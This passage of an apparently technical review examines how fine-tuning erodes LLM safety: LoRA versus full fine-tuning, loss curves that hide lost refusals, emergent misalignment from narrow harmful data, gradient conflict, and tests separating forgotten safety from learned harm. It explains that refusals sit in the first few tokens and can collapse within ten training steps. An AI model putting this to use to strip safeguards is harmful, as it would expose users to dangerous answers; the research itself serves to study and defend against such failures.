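PiSSA looks about 50% better than LoRA at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and more than 20% worse at $1.1\times10^{-3}$, but their best results differ by 0.2 points. PiSSA peaks at a lower learning rate because $A$ and $B$ both start large, so a small change in either one changes $W$ a lot.

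This finding has two limits. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha=r$ in every run, so they didn't test whether a larger $\alpha$ would make the methods perform differently. They also measured accuracy but not forgetting, and they note that some variants may still be better at preserving what the model already knew.

SaLoRA, SafeLoRA and other safety defences modify LoRA, so a difference between one of them and plain LoRA at a single learning rate may only reflect how much each model learned.

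### What a LoRA-only safety result supports

Studies that use only LoRA can still show how datasets differ. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using narrow sets of harmful answers. The resulting misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic, such as medicine. Such a comparison is good evidence about the data if every dataset uses the same adapter settings. The measured rates of misalignment are less likely to carry over to full fine-tuning, because they also depend on rank, $\alpha$, target modules and learning rate.

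If LoRA makes a model harmful, a low-rank change to the weights is enough to make it harmful. Full fine-tuning could reach the same weights, but it might not when trained on the same data. An adapter with very few weights can't learn each bad answer separately, so it might learn a general tendency to give bad answers where full fine-tuning would learn something narrower. This could matter for emergent misalignment, which researchers have produced with single rank-1 adapters.

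A LoRA run that leaves a model safe is weaker evidence that the data are harmless than a full fine-tuning run with the same result. The learning rate may have been too low, the adapters may have covered only the attention layers, or the run may have ended while $B$ was still small. High accuracy on unseen task examples would make these explanations less likely.

To show that LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning, researchers need to compare the two at the same task performance. Suppose LoRA reaches 68% task accuracy with 7% harmful answers, and full fine-tuning reaches 72% with 12%. The difference in harm might come from the method or from full fine-tuning having learned more of the task. Researchers could run full fine-tuning at several lower learning rates, save checkpoints, and compare LoRA's harm rate with that of a checkpoint at 68% accuracy. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that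 the gap could shrink or reverse, but they measured forgetting as loss on ordinary text. Refusals may behave differently, since they were more fragile than general usefulness in the noise test by Kwak and colleagues.

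## What loss curves show and what they hide

Most fine-tuning papers plot the loss falling during the run. The plot is good for checking whether a model learned its training data, but it is much worse at detecting lost refusals, because a model can stop refusing while its average loss changes by less than the normal variation between batches.

### Reading three curves together

Training loss is the error on the batches used for training. Most software computes it just before each update, so during the first epoch it measures the model's error on examples the model hasn't trained on yet. From the second epoch on, a low training loss can also mean that the model has memorized the examples. Held-out loss is the error on examples kept out of training. The third curve is the gradient norm.

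The table lists the common shapes. The causes are rules of thumb, and most shapes have more than one.

| Shape | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gradient norm | Usual causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off slightly higher | Level or slowly shrinking | Ordinary learning |
| Growing gap | Keeps falling | Levels off or rises | Often shrinks towards zero | Memorization |
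| Drops between epochs | Steps down as each epoch starts | Level or rising | Often drops too | Memorization, reshuffling or logging |
| Spike | Jumps, then recovers | Little lasting change | Jumps at the same step | An odd batch, or a learning rate near its limit |
| Early plateau | Level from near the start | Level | Near zero, or large and erratic | A learning rate that is too low or too high, or frozen weights |
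| Divergence | Rises and stays high | Rises | Grows without limit | A learning rate that is far too high, or numerical overflow |

The height of a plateau helps to identify its cause. The failed BERT runs stuck at 0.69 were guessing between two answers, and a model guessing among four would stick at 1.39. A plateau can also be harmless, because human-written answers are never fully predictable and the loss can't fall below that uncertainty. In a diverging run, it helps to compare the loss with 10.4, which is the loss of a model that gives equal probability to each of 32,000 possible tokens. A loss above that means the model is confidently wrong.

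A loss spike usually matters little if the loss recovers within a few steps. But a checkpoint saved during a spike can behave very differently from neighbouring checkpoints, and a removed backdoor can return at the same time as a spike.

Held-out loss can rise even as a model gets more answers right. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions. At first it gets 70 right and gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. After more training it gets 75 right but gives each chosen answer a probability of 0.99. The average loss is now 1.16, because each of the 25 confident mistakes has a loss of 4.6. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, in which test accuracy stays stable while test perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rises quickly. The overtrained models were also less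 robust and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data, so stable test accuracy doesn't rule out other damage.

### Drops at epoch boundaries

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, describe a model fine-tuned for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. Its training loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second, but barely improved within the later epochs. They first suspected a bug, such as accidentally training on the validation questions. But other developers had seen the same curve with different code, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

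To test whether the model was memorizing examples after seeing them once, they then trained for two epochs with the examples in the same order, raising and lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on examples first seen at a high learning rate and rose again on those first seen at a low rate, which the model would have memorized less well. Held-out loss rose while training loss fell, as the model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

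Reshuffling the data each epoch can produce a similar drop. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, trained small BERT models from scratch with Adam. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each epoch and then rose slowly until the next one. Reshuffling puts some examples from the end of one epoch near the start of the next, before their effect on the model has faded. The pattern nearly vanished when Liu and Ma kept the order fixed, and disappeared when they drew every batch at random from the whole dataset. They argue that the pattern doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting, although larger models showed it more strongly.

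A drop in loss that persists when the data order is fixed, as in Howard and Whitaker's test, is better evidence of memorization. But a fixed order can also produce its own patterns in the loss. In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), a language model with a billion weights was trained on documents in a repeating cycle. Its loss on a given document rose after training on that document, then began to fall before the model saw it again.

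Researchers can also test for memorization directly by giving the model the start of a training example and comparing its continuation with the original. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) measured the overlap in short word sequences after each of eight epochs. Examples that the models later reproduced word for word tended to show more overlap than others in the epoch before, so this overlap can serve as an early warning. Memorization matters in safety experiments because a model that recites its harmful training answers may not have learned to give harmful answers to new requests.

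### Smoothing and logging choices

Plotting software often smooths the loss with a running average. If each plotted value is 99% the previous plotted value and 1% the new loss, and the loss suddenly drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the plotted value is still 0.61 after 100 steps, so the drop looks gradual. Averaging over blocks of steps can also hide a spike. If one batch has a loss of 6 and the others have a loss of 1, the 50-step average rises to only 1.1.

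Logging can also create features in a loss curve that don't reflect changes in the model. Some training scripts display the average loss since the start of the current epoch. If the loss falls evenly from 1.0 to 0.6 during the first epoch, the display shows 0.8 at the end of it. The average then resets, and the display shows about 0.6 at the next step. This looks like a sudden drop at the epoch boundary, although the model did not change abruptly there.

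The loss curve also depends on which tokens are averaged. If a script counts prompt tokens as well as response tokens, a 200-token prompt makes up 95% of the tokens in an example with a 10-token answer, and the curve mostly tracks how well the model predicts the prompts. Dropout is usually on during training and off during evaluation, so training loss can sit above held-out loss early in a run without anything being wrong.

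### How a model can stop refusing while its loss barely moves

Take a 300-token refusal whose first token, perhaps "I" in "I cannot help with that", has a probability of 0.9 before fine-tuning and 0.1 after. Nothing else changes. The loss on that token rises from $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ to $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$, and the average over the response rises by

$$\frac{2.303 - 0.105}{300} = 0.007$$

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of the first token of a 300-token refusal from about 90% to about 10% and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged. The average loss on that refusal rises by only about 0.007 per token. If the first token decides whether the model refuses, its refusal rate has also fallen from about 90% to about 10%. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over a batch of 64 varies by about 0.05 from chance alone, seven times the rise.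 Most fine-tuning datasets also contain few refusals, so even this small rise would be missing from the usual loss curves.

Real models come close to this example. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. They also compared its token probabilities on harmful answers with those of the base model, which had no safety training. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, was far larger in the first few tokens than later. Making the base model start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%, so much of what refusal training adds could come from learning how to begin a reply.

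The damage from fine-tuning is also concentrated in those tokens. On 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at the start of the response, and ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. Harmless data had a similar but milder effect. The chat model had learned to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new datasets went straight to the answer, so the first tokens again received large gradients. ASR reached 22.1% after ten steps on Samsum, a dataset of conversation summaries, and 25.5% after a full run of more than 600 steps. On SQL Create Context, which turns questions into database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%. On both datasets, at least 85% of the increase came in the first ten steps, all of which would fall within the first point of a plot averaged over 50 steps.

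Qi and colleagues built a defence on this finding. It penalizes changes in the model's predictions, much more strongly for the first five tokens than for later ones. In their main comparison, it cut ASR after training on the harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%, and after Samsum from 23.4% to 3.2%. But the defended runs also had ten steps of learning-rate warm-up, and the undefended runs had none. Their appendix separates the two:

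| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR after harmful examples | ASR after Samsum | ASR after SQL Create Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no warm-up | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Standard, warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Defence, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Defence, warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The defence clearly works against harmful examples. But on Samsum, warm-up alone gives almost the whole benefit, and the defence without warm-up does nothing. Warm-up removes the equivalent of only about five full-size steps from a run of more than 600, and summarization scores were about the same with and without it (51.9 and 51.7). The loss curves with and without warm-up would probably look alike after the first few steps.

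Refusal training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, with a staged version. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the unsafe token at each position in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for the standard method and 9.0 for the staged one. Plotting loss or suppression by token position shows such differences, which a single average hides.

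Behaviour can also change late, after the task curve has flattened. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and compared them at successive checkpoints with controls trained on secure code. By step 8 of 40, one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had completed 93% of its learning on the coding task, and its alignment still matched the control's. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had completed on average 93% of their task learning by the last checkpoint at which their alignment showed no statistically significant difference from the control's. Smaller differences could have started earlier and gone undetected, since each test used only 720 answers.

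### Training loss as a predictor of misalignment

Training loss can help predict behaviour, even if behaviour can change while the loss looks flat. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues found that lower loss on the narrow training data generally went with worse behaviour on unrelated questions. They trained LoRA adapters on two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights and on Microsoft's Phi-4. The six datasets contained insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, car maintenance advice, and the most upvoted and most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. A judge model scored the models' answers to the unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and for alignment with human values.

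In most combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell. A fall in loss from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore goes with about as much extra misalignment as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, although it looks only a quarter as large on a linear axis. This may explain some of the late changes in behaviour, and is a good reason to plot the loss on a logarithmic axis.

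Zhang and colleagues show the relation across datasets only in plots. They measured its strength in a narrower test, training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. The table gives the correlation between training loss and alignment score, where 1 would mean that a higher loss always went with a proportionally higher score. The last column gives the largest exception, a pair of runs in which the one with the lower loss also had the better alignment score.

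| Test questions | Number | Correlation | Largest exception (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 24 | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| General user questions | 200 | 0.51 | 4.1 |

The exceptions shrank as the number of questions grew, so most of the 16-point gap was probably noise. The researchers found no schedule that taught the model the financial advice equally well and left it noticeably better aligned. But on the general questions, the correlation was 0.51, so loss accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in alignment between runs. The runs used two learning rates, $1\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, and the difference between those groups may explain part of the correlation.

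The relation between loss and misalignment also had exceptions across models. When Phi-4 trained on the financial advice, the loss fell quickly and then saturated, so it no longer distinguished the runs. Misalignment also fluctuated more when the loss was small. Even the most upvoted chemistry answers produced some broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't depend on the training answers being bad. All the models trained with LoRA, so the relation may differ for full fine-tuning.

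### Thresholds that make gradual changes look sudden

Many safety scores count the answers that cross a line, such as the alignment cutoff of 30 that Rao and colleagues used. Suppose the average alignment score falls by ten points at every checkpoint, and individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10:

| Average alignment score | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
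| Share of answers below 30 | 0% | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% |

The average loss falls steadily, but the misalignment rate stays near zero and then shoots up. Refusals can also change abruptly when testers always take the model's most likely token instead of sampling. The model then refuses every time until another opening becomes more likely than the refusal, and never after that.

The best-known version of this argument concerns model size. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. For example, a model that gets each token right with probability $p$ gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability of about $p^5$. As $p$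 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, that probability rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Test size also matters for safety, since a test with 80 requests can't measure an attack success rate between zero and 1.25%.

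Later studies found jumps that remain under a different score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability models gave the correct answer on two multiple-choice exams, and it still began to rise once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that the usual numerical definition of a jump can miss obvious ones, such as scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for successively larger models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes smoothly. Models trained with different seeds still fell into separate groups, so thresholds alone didn't cause the split. The highest token loss would also suit refusals better than average loss, because averaging can hide one very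 unlikely token among 299 others.

A continuous score therefore helps to check a sudden change, but isn't conclusive on its own. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger case by testing whether several continuous measures jump at the same point in training.

One safety measure is the probability that a model begins its response with a refusal, averaged over a fixed set of harmful requests. Another is how much fine-tuning shifts the model's preference between an aligned and a misaligned answer written in advance for each question. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports this shift alongside the usual rate of misaligned answers for models trained on medical, financial and sports data. The financial model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time and the medical model 26.8%, but their preferences shifted by almost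 the same amount (0.296 and 0.290) on ten held-out pairs of answers. The two measures can disagree because the rate depends on what each model generates, while the preference shift is measured on fixed answers, which in this case the medical model wrote.

Replacing the threshold doesn't fix problems with the questions or the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that misalignment rates depend on all three and can fail to distinguish misalignment from lost ability. It tested 8 models and 13 datasets and reports that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, so a curve for each type of misbehaviour is more informative than one total.

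### Curves to ask for

A claim that an intervention had no effect needs evidence that the run could have shown one:

- **Held-out loss and task accuracy for every arm.**
- **Safety scores at several checkpoints, including some from the first ten steps.** An early change can happen in both arms.
- **A continuous safety measure with the spread across seeds.** It can reveal a shift that hasn't yet crossed the threshold.
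- **The same measure after harmless fine-tuning.** *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) counts a shift only if it is consistent across 200 multiple-choice questions and larger than harmless fine-tuning produces in the same model. A result inside that range could be no effect or one too small to detect.

A claim of a sudden change, such as the claimed phase transition in emergent misalignment, needs different plots:

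- **Unsmoothed loss, with the learning rate and epoch boundaries on the same axis.** A jump that coincides with the end of warm-up or a new epoch may come from the schedule or the data order.
- **Several checkpoints within the jump.** With one checkpoint before it and one after, any change looks sudden.
- **The average score and its distribution beside the thresholded rate.** If the average moves steadily while the rate leaps, the threshold made the jump.
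- **Each seed as its own line.** If ten runs jump at ten different steps, their average rises gradually and hides a real transition.

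## Forgotten safety, learned harm, or a broken model

A harmfulness score can rise after fine-tuning for three reasons, and all three can occur in the same run. The model may have forgotten its safety training (catastrophic forgetting), so it answers requests it used to refuse. The new examples may have taught it a harmful disposition, so it gives dangerous advice even to people who asked for something harmless. Or training may have damaged the model so badly that it no longer answers coherently, and the judge scores the nonsense as unsafe.

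The three causes call for different responses. A developer can often restore lost refusals with a few safety examples. A harmful disposition is a reason to inspect the training data, and a broken model should be retrained with less aggressive settings.

Asking harmless questions is a quick first test, because a model that has only stopped refusing should still give sound advice about a headache or a savings account, while a model with a harmful disposition gives bad advice there too. The content of harmful answers is also evidence. Fraser and colleagues used Google's Perspective API to estimate how toxic their fine-tuned models' hate speech was. After training on Dolly, Mistral's average and worst toxicity both rose. Llama-3.2-1B also complied with more requests, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less, and some of them contained nothing hateful. It seems to have lost its refusals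 without learning much malice, although a model this small may simply be bad at writing hate speech.

### Why new training overwrites old behaviour

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the new examples. Let $g_{\text{task}}$ be the gradient of that loss and $g_{\text{safe}}$ the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals. One step of plain gradient descent changes the refusal loss by about

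$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

If the task and safety gradients point the same way, learning the task also strengthens refusals. If they are perpendicular, the step doesn't change refusals. If they oppose each other, refusals become less likely. For example, in a model with two weights, a safety gradient of (1, 1) and a task gradient of (−3, 1) have a dot product of −2. At a learning rate of 0.01, one step lowers the task loss by about 0.1 and raises the refusal loss by about 0.02. Training doesn't compute the refusal loss, so nothing corrects the rise, and it accumulates over the run.

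Other abilities disappear in the same way. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's maths accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. When asked to write only in lowercase, it solved a polynomial problem correctly but used a capital R.

An added loss term can preserve a model's original behaviour during fine-tuning. *Learning to Stay Safe* penalizes the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's, and raises the penalty on batches that look risky. After 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 96.9% without protection and 3.7% with the penalty. Another defence with a fixed constraint reached 4.3%, so most of the benefit came from having a constraint, not from adjusting its strength. The penalty applies only to prompts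 in the training data, so if those are all maths problems, it does little to constrain how the model answers a request for a weapon.

### Whether the gradients really conflict

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* measured both kinds of gradient in three chat models. It split each gradient matrix into patterns of different strengths, using the same decomposition as Muon, and calculated the ten strongest patterns' share of the total squared strength.

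| Model | Safety gradient | Maths gradient | Code gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 32% | 40% |

Safety gradients are therefore low-rank, meaning that most of the gradient lies in a few directions. A single refusal example gave nearly the same directions as a full batch. One reason may be that refusals resemble each other, while maths solutions differ from problem to problem. Researchers could test this by measuring the gradient for varied harmless questions that all have the same stock answer.

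The same paper tracked the angle between the gradients while Llama-3.1-8B trained, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The gradient from harmful data pointed strongly against the safety gradient. For maths and code, the similarity fluctuated around zero but was mostly negative.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention that removed the task gradient's components along the ten or so main safety directions whenever the task and safety gradients conflicted. After training on database queries, the model had an ASR of zero, compared with 28.5% for plain fine-tuning, and almost the same task score (0.980 and 0.983). Since the model learned the task, undertraining can't explain its safety.

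Mistral's attack success rate fell from 23.6% before any fine-tuning to 1.8% after protected training on maths. Removing gradients that oppose the safety gradient should only prevent damage, so the improvement must have another cause. The researchers kept every update that agreed with the safety gradient, and those updates may have strengthened refusals.

Adam also rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a task gradient perpendicular to the safety gradient can still produce a step that raises the refusal loss. The paper's proofs concern plain gradient descent, while its experiments used AdamW. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the cleaned task gradient is (−0.1, 0.1), which is perpendicular to it. If the two weights' gradients have typical recent sizes of 0.1 and 1, Adam moves the first weight by $\eta$ and the second by $-0.1\eta$. That step raises the refusal loss by about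 $0.9\eta$.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conflict is the main cause. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient of harmful examples, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 least similar. The three versions had received different amounts of safety training. ASR ended between 53% and 55%, against 63% to 83% for 100 random examples. With the ranking method of Guan and colleagues, the least risky examples gave 62% to 71%, and in one of the three models they did more damage than random ones. Avoiding conflict therefore reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. However, even the 100 least similar examples may conflict with refusals to some degree, so these results don't show that the damage can happen without conflict.

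Even if the first updates avoid safety-sensitive directions, the curvature of the task loss can also bend the path of training into them later, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026). The paper derives that the drop in alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would make the drop sixteen times as large. The exponent makes sense if movement into those directions accelerates, growing with the square of time, and the drop in alignment grows with the square of that movement. Defences that choose their safe directions only once, before training, are the most exposed to this.

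That kind of slow start is hard to reconcile with the runs in which Qi and colleagues saw most of the rise in ASR within ten steps. Those runs had no warm-up, and their first steps affected the opening tokens of the reply very strongly, so the two results may describe different kinds of damage.

### Drift towards a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights themselves. They trained a model on harmful answers and subtracted its original weights, which gave them a "danger direction" $V$. They built a safety direction in the same way from preference training on safe answers. To check the directions, they moved the model along each one and found that it became steadily less safe or more safe, as expected. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far it had moved along each direction:

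$$p(t) = \frac{(\theta_t-\theta_0)\cdot V}{\lVert V\rVert}$$

Qwen3-8B, trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. As its projection onto the danger direction rose from 0 to 6, a reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score also fell in two phases. Llama-3.1-8B's did so on Dolly but fell more evenly on Alpaca.

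The overlap between the harmless fine-tuning and the danger direction is not clear evidence that harmless data teaches harm, because Wang and colleagues produced both by supervised training on direct answers but made the safety direction by a different method. The two supervised runs may overlap because both teach the model to answer directly in the style of a dataset. A third direction, from supervised training on another harmless dataset, would show how much of the overlap is related to danger.

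Their comparison of dataset sizes also mixes the effects of content and training length. The projection grew from about 8 with 3,000 Alpaca examples to 12 with 50,000, but with ten epochs and a batch size of 8, training also grew from 3,750 to 62,500 steps.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of individual examples. They scored each Dolly example by how much it pushed the weights towards danger rather than safety, then formed five groups of 1,000 examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. After training on each group, Qwen3-8B had ASRs of 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, in that order. Because the groups were the same size, the differences came from their content.

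### Lost or only suppressed

A model that has stopped doing something may still be able to do it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguished losing a behavior from losing the underlying ability, using an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. They pre-trained small models on the full language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the grammar rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But when one of the omitted rules appeared earlier in a text, the models could still interpret it and predict what came next. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

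The time until a model stopped using the deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it stopped understanding them was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a third therefore made the first change take three times as many steps and the second nine times as many. This is expected under Adam if consistent gradients drive the first change and accumulated noise drives the second. The researchers also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed. Understanding still decayed at the same speed, which again suggests that noise drives the decay.

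A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their starting values delayed or prevented the loss of understanding, but didn't slow the loss of the behaviour. If refusals behave similarly, this would explain why such a penalty hardly lowered ASR in Kwak and colleagues' experiments.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone, which stopped writing French within 100 steps. When French returned to training before about step 100, the model recovered at once. After that, it relearned French far more slowly. The evidence for larger models is weaker, because two Qwen coding models showed the gap only in some cases. Unlike most safety experiments, these also only narrowed what a model produces, without teaching it anything new.

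Refusals seem to survive inside a fine-tuned model in a similar way. Guo and colleagues decoded the internal state after each layer of Llama-3.1-8B as if it were the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the words of a refusal still gained strength from layer to layer, but the words of a compliant answer gained more. They also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layers cause the failure, but this test can't show that, because the model computes its next word almost directly from the copied state. The copy would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

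### Tests that separate the causes

Each row of the table gives the results one would usually expect from each cause. Several of the tests can tell only two of the three causes apart.

| Test | Forgotten safety | Learned harm | Broken model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data of matched length and format | Harm rises about as much | Harm rises much less | Depends on the format |
| Capability and coherence scores | Mostly normal | Mostly normal | Low |
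| Changed prompt format | Refusals may return | Bad advice often continues | Normal replies may return |
| Brief safety retraining | Refusals return quickly | Refusals return, bad advice may remain | Replies stay poor |
| Random weight change of equal size | Usually little effect | Usually little effect | Similar damage if the run moved too far |
| Interpolation to the original weights | Refusals return | Harm fades | Coherence returns |

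**Matched harmless data.** The control should match the harmful dataset in number of examples, format and approximate answer length. For a dataset of bad medical advice, that means good medical answers to the same questions. If the control does as much damage as the treated run, the bad advice didn't cause it, although forgetting and breakage both remain possible. The control by Fraser and colleagues, which used the model's own answers, tests only whether fine-tuning itself does damage when the content isn't new. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than at the start, and by the end of training it was only slightly less safe than at the start.

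Capability and coherence scores can change how a headline result should be interpreted. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability after fine-tuning as mild, but their figures for Llama-3.1-8B are less reassuring. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Training on Alpaca | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
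| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned model was nearly guessing, so its 71% ASR may partly reflect a broken model. The LoRA model trained on 5,000 examples is much better evidence of lost refusals because its ability was almost intact. The LoRA run on 100 examples lasted at most 20 steps, so its unchanged scores may only mean that it learned very little.

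A capability score can miss a loss of coherence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and measured how many different positions they took. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The narrowly fine-tuned models had a larger spread, equivalent to multiplying the number of positions by 1.1 to 2.3. Most of them still did as well as before on GSM8K, but two of the least consistent, trained on insecure code and on reward hacks (ways of gaming a test), lost 16 and 20 points. The paper warns that this may confound the interpretation of their behaviour. A model can also do very well on the task it was fine-tuned on and write nonsense in response to a safety question, so researchers have to measure coherence on the safety replies themselves.

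To check whether fine-tuning removed a model's refusals, testers can pose the same harmful requests in the training data's template, in the original chat template and in another language. If refusals return in any of these, the model hasn't lost them. Luo and colleagues cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) among studies in which alternative prompts or hidden representations brought back abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed. If refusals don't return, the testers may just not have found the right prompt. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) shows that testing with prompts can mislead. Its models were trained to give random answers to a task so that they would forget the skill. They stopped answering correctly, but linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal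 states, could still recover the correct answers.

**Brief retraining.** In the models Guo and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples removed most refusals, and ten safety examples then brought ASR back to zero. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Relearning much faster than the original learning suggests that something survived. To check this, researchers should give the same ten examples to a base model that never had safety training. If it also learned to refuse at once, fast relearning would be weak evidence, because refusing may just be easy to learn. They should also test harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. In one of Guo and colleagues' models, accuracy on BoolQ fell by more than ten points during the repair.

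Guo and colleagues also forced replies to begin with "I'm sorry", without retraining. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, which they took as a sign that the knowledge of what to refuse was still there. But Qi and colleagues got a similar drop by forcing a refusal opening on a base model with no safety training. The opening itself can therefore produce much of the effect, which weakens the evidence that the knowledge remained.

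Researchers can add random noise of the same length as the trained update to each weight matrix and test the model again. If the noisy model stays safe and coherent, the direction of the trained update caused the harm. If it also writes nonsense, the run moved the weights too far, whatever data it used. Simple noise spreads over every pattern in a matrix, while trained updates concentrate in a few, so a closer control keeps the strengths of the update's patterns and randomizes only their directions. Researchers also need to test more than one random direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 random directions to estimate a model's safety margin. Peng and colleagues found that larger models tolerate larger random changes, so researchers have to repeat the test for each model. The test can't distinguish forgotten safety from learned harm, because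 both depend on direction.

**Interpolation.** The researchers mix the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

With LoRA this only requires multiplying the adapter's scale by $\lambda$. They then plot harm, task accuracy and coherence for values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. If harm disappears at $\lambda = 0.6$ while the task score holds, the harm wasn't necessary for the task. The curves seldom distinguish forgotten safety from learned harm, because both fade as $\lambda$ decreases. The straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights also passes through weights that the run never visited, so strange behaviour at intermediate values of $\lambda$ may not have occurred during training.

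### Capability and safety measured together

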